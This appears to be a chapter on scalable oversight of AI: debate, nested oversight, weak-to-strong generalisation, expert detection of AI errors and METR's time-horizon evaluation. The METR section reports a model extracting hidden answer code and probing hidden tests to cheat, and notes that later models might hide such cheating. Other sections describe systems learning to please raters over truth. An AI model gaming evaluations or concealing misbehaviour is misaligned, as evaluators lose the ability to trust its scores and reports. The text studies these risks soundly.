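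Debate helps only if the judge follows the evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read AI-written debates about which of two suspects in a detective story was guilty. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to sway readers through presentation, sometimes the side accusing the culprit and sometimes the side accusing an innocent person. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side. The study used only rewrites that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so an arbitrary change of style would probably have less effect. But training could select for persuasive presentation in much the same way.

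Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this difference, because the study used only four stories and kept the order fixed within each. Two of the stories may have been harder to solve. The debates gave readers little help overall, since the two figures average 52%.

Some researchers have tried replacing debate with cooperation. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step. The weakest AI judge did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, while two stronger judges did about 3% worse. No people took part, so it is unclear whether human judges would resemble the weakest judge or the stronger two.

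### Oversight in several steps

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) measured how oversight changes with the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. It had language models oversee one another in four games, including debate and a search for harmful code hidden in a program, and rated them on an Elo scale, as in chess. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), overseers succeeded most often in debate for a given gap in ability, but success fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

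The study also examined nested oversight, in which people check a system slightly stronger than themselves, then use it to help check a stronger one. A hypothetical example shows why this might help and where it stops helping. In it, an overseer succeeds 95% of the time against a system of equal strength, and every 400 Elo points of disadvantage divides its odds of success by ten.

| Steps to a system 400 points stronger | Success at each step | Success at every step |
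|---|---|---|
| One step of 400 points | 66% | 66% |
| Two steps of 200 points | 86% | 73% |
| Four steps of 100 points | 91% | 70% |

Smaller steps are easier, but each one adds another chance of trusting an untrustworthy system. With these numbers, two steps are best, and they still fail more than a quarter of the time. The calculation assumes that failures at different steps are independent. If one untrustworthy system helped the next pass its check, the failure rate would be higher.

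### Learning more than the labels contain

A capable system might learn what raters meant from the labels they managed to give, even if they can't keep up with it. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of this idea in 2023, which they called weak-to-strong generalisation. They used a small language model in place of the human rater and trained a larger model on its labels, including the mistakes. The larger model usually did better than the small one but worse than when it was trained on correct labels.

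They measured the result as the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

(accuracy with weak labels − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the small model is right 60% of the time, and the larger one reaches 72% with the small model's labels and 90% with correct labels, the share of the gap recovered is 12/30, or 40%.

A large student model can outperform a smaller teacher because it already knows a great deal before it trains on the teacher's labels. The labels mainly have to indicate which task to do, and random mistakes in them are hard to learn. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. If raters consistently reward confident but wrong answers, what raters approve of predicts the labels better than what is true, and a capable system could learn to predict approval. Burns and colleagues recognised that a much stronger model might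 imitate its teacher's mistakes more easily than the students in their experiments imitated the mistakes of small models.

The method also recovered less of the gap when reward models were trained on human preferences than it did on standard language tasks. That is discouraging because preferences are the labels that matter most for RLHF. The larger models' original training text probably also included examples of people solving similar tasks, and a system with abilities beyond any person's would have no such examples to draw on.

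### How much experts catch now

Sandwiching takes the experts' verdicts as correct, but experts also miss things. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI judge that scores teaching videos and tested whether people would notice its mistakes. Twelve university-educated raters with teaching experience scored 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, marked how far they agreed, and could change their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones. They excluded errors that raters couldn't have verified from the video, which left 26.

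The researchers had told the experts that the AI could be wrong and that they should verify its scores, but the experts flagged only 44% of these planted errors. They also wrongly flagged 10% of the AI's correct scores. In the terms of the earlier model, c − f was 34 percentage points, so their verdicts were well above chance. They caught 55% of errors of four points on the five-point scale, but only 29% of errors of two points.

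The experts changed their own scores in only 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error, compared with 17% where it was correct. An expert who had already scored the video correctly and then spotted the AI's mistake had no reason to change their score, so the low rate doesn't necessarily mean that the experts missed the errors. When experts revised their scores after seeing a planted error, 17% of the new scores moved towards the error and away from the reference score.

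The AI also found a real error that all 12 experts had missed. A biology video placed the copying of DNA in the first phase of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but the copying happens before meiosis begins. The experts had all accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. If each expert had an independent 44% chance of catching an error, all 12 would miss it about once in a thousand times. Experts who lack the same knowledge will miss the same error, so adding more of them doesn't help.

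Dong and colleagues report that the experts' scores became more accurate after they saw the AI's scores, with the average error falling from 0.87 to 0.73 points on videos and qualities without planted errors. However, the experts were scoring the videos for the second time, and no comparison group rescored them without the AI. Error was measured against reference scores from one researcher who had read the AI's comments, and the improvement was smaller when measured against scores based only on the experts' first ratings.

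Experts judge AI work better when they have spent months on the exact question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and wrote full papers. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

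These reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Both papers were also rejects, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have the same record, and the study can't show how often such experts would turn down good AI research. Still, the experts described specific faults, many of which AI reviewers raised independently. The AI reviewers had listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

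Ordinary expert review is much less dependable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two committees reviewed the same submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. An AI-written paper that passes such a review may have passed by luck, especially if the AI's developer submitted many papers and reported only the successes.

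The authors who judged the agents in this study were still better researchers than the agents, so their verdicts support using approval when the expert is more capable, but they do not test premise 6. Agents already do well on research tasks that a program can score. Kirgis and colleagues list one project in which agents improved weak-to-strong training and outperformed a human baseline.

### A score that depends on catching cheats

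Automatic scoring reduces the need for human approval, but someone still has to decide whether a system earned its score fairly. METR (2026) faced this problem when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

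The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these a robust measure of what the model can do. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense when the question is whether the model completed the task as set. But this may underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly but took a shortcut. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which explains the enormous uncertainty.

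The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and the two differ only in how METR handled the cheating it had found. Cheating that METR missed would count as success under all three methods. If a later model hid its cheating better, its score would rise under METR's standard method even if it was no better at the tasks.

METR found the model's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it was easy to see, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR could become more concerned, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. Once a system can hide its problems, a drop in the number that evaluators find, or a rise in their approval, could mean either that the system has improved or that it is hiding more.

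### Proofs that need no approval

Mathematicians can check some proofs without relying on anyone's judgement. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules. The proof must be written in a formal language that leaves nothing implicit, and the program accepts it only if every step follows, regardless of whether the proof is elegant, its author sounds confident, or any person could have found it. In the earlier model, f is zero for a complete formal proof, and c falls below one only to the extent that the checker has bugs.

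Checking proofs by computer also works for results that no expert knows in advance, where sandwiching would have no gold labels. OpenAI's reported solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, is a claim of this kind. Liu and colleagues mention it as a sign of how ambitious AI-assisted mathematics has become. A person might need months to check a long new proof by hand. If the proof is written in a formal language, a computer can check the steps, and people can concentrate on whether the theorem is the one they wanted.

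A person still has to judge whether a formally proved condition captures what the developer wants. Suppose that a developer asks an agent for a sorting program, with a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this condition, and a proof assistant will correctly accept the proof. The developer also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input. The full condition is much shorter than most programs, so a person has a good chance of getting it right, but a condition for a whole operating system would be far harder to write and check.

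Formal proof can also cover only what people can state exactly. A proof assistant could confirm that the calculation of lost pay in Dana's legal strategy follows from the figures she supplied, but not whether a judge would believe her account or whether she would be glad she had sued.
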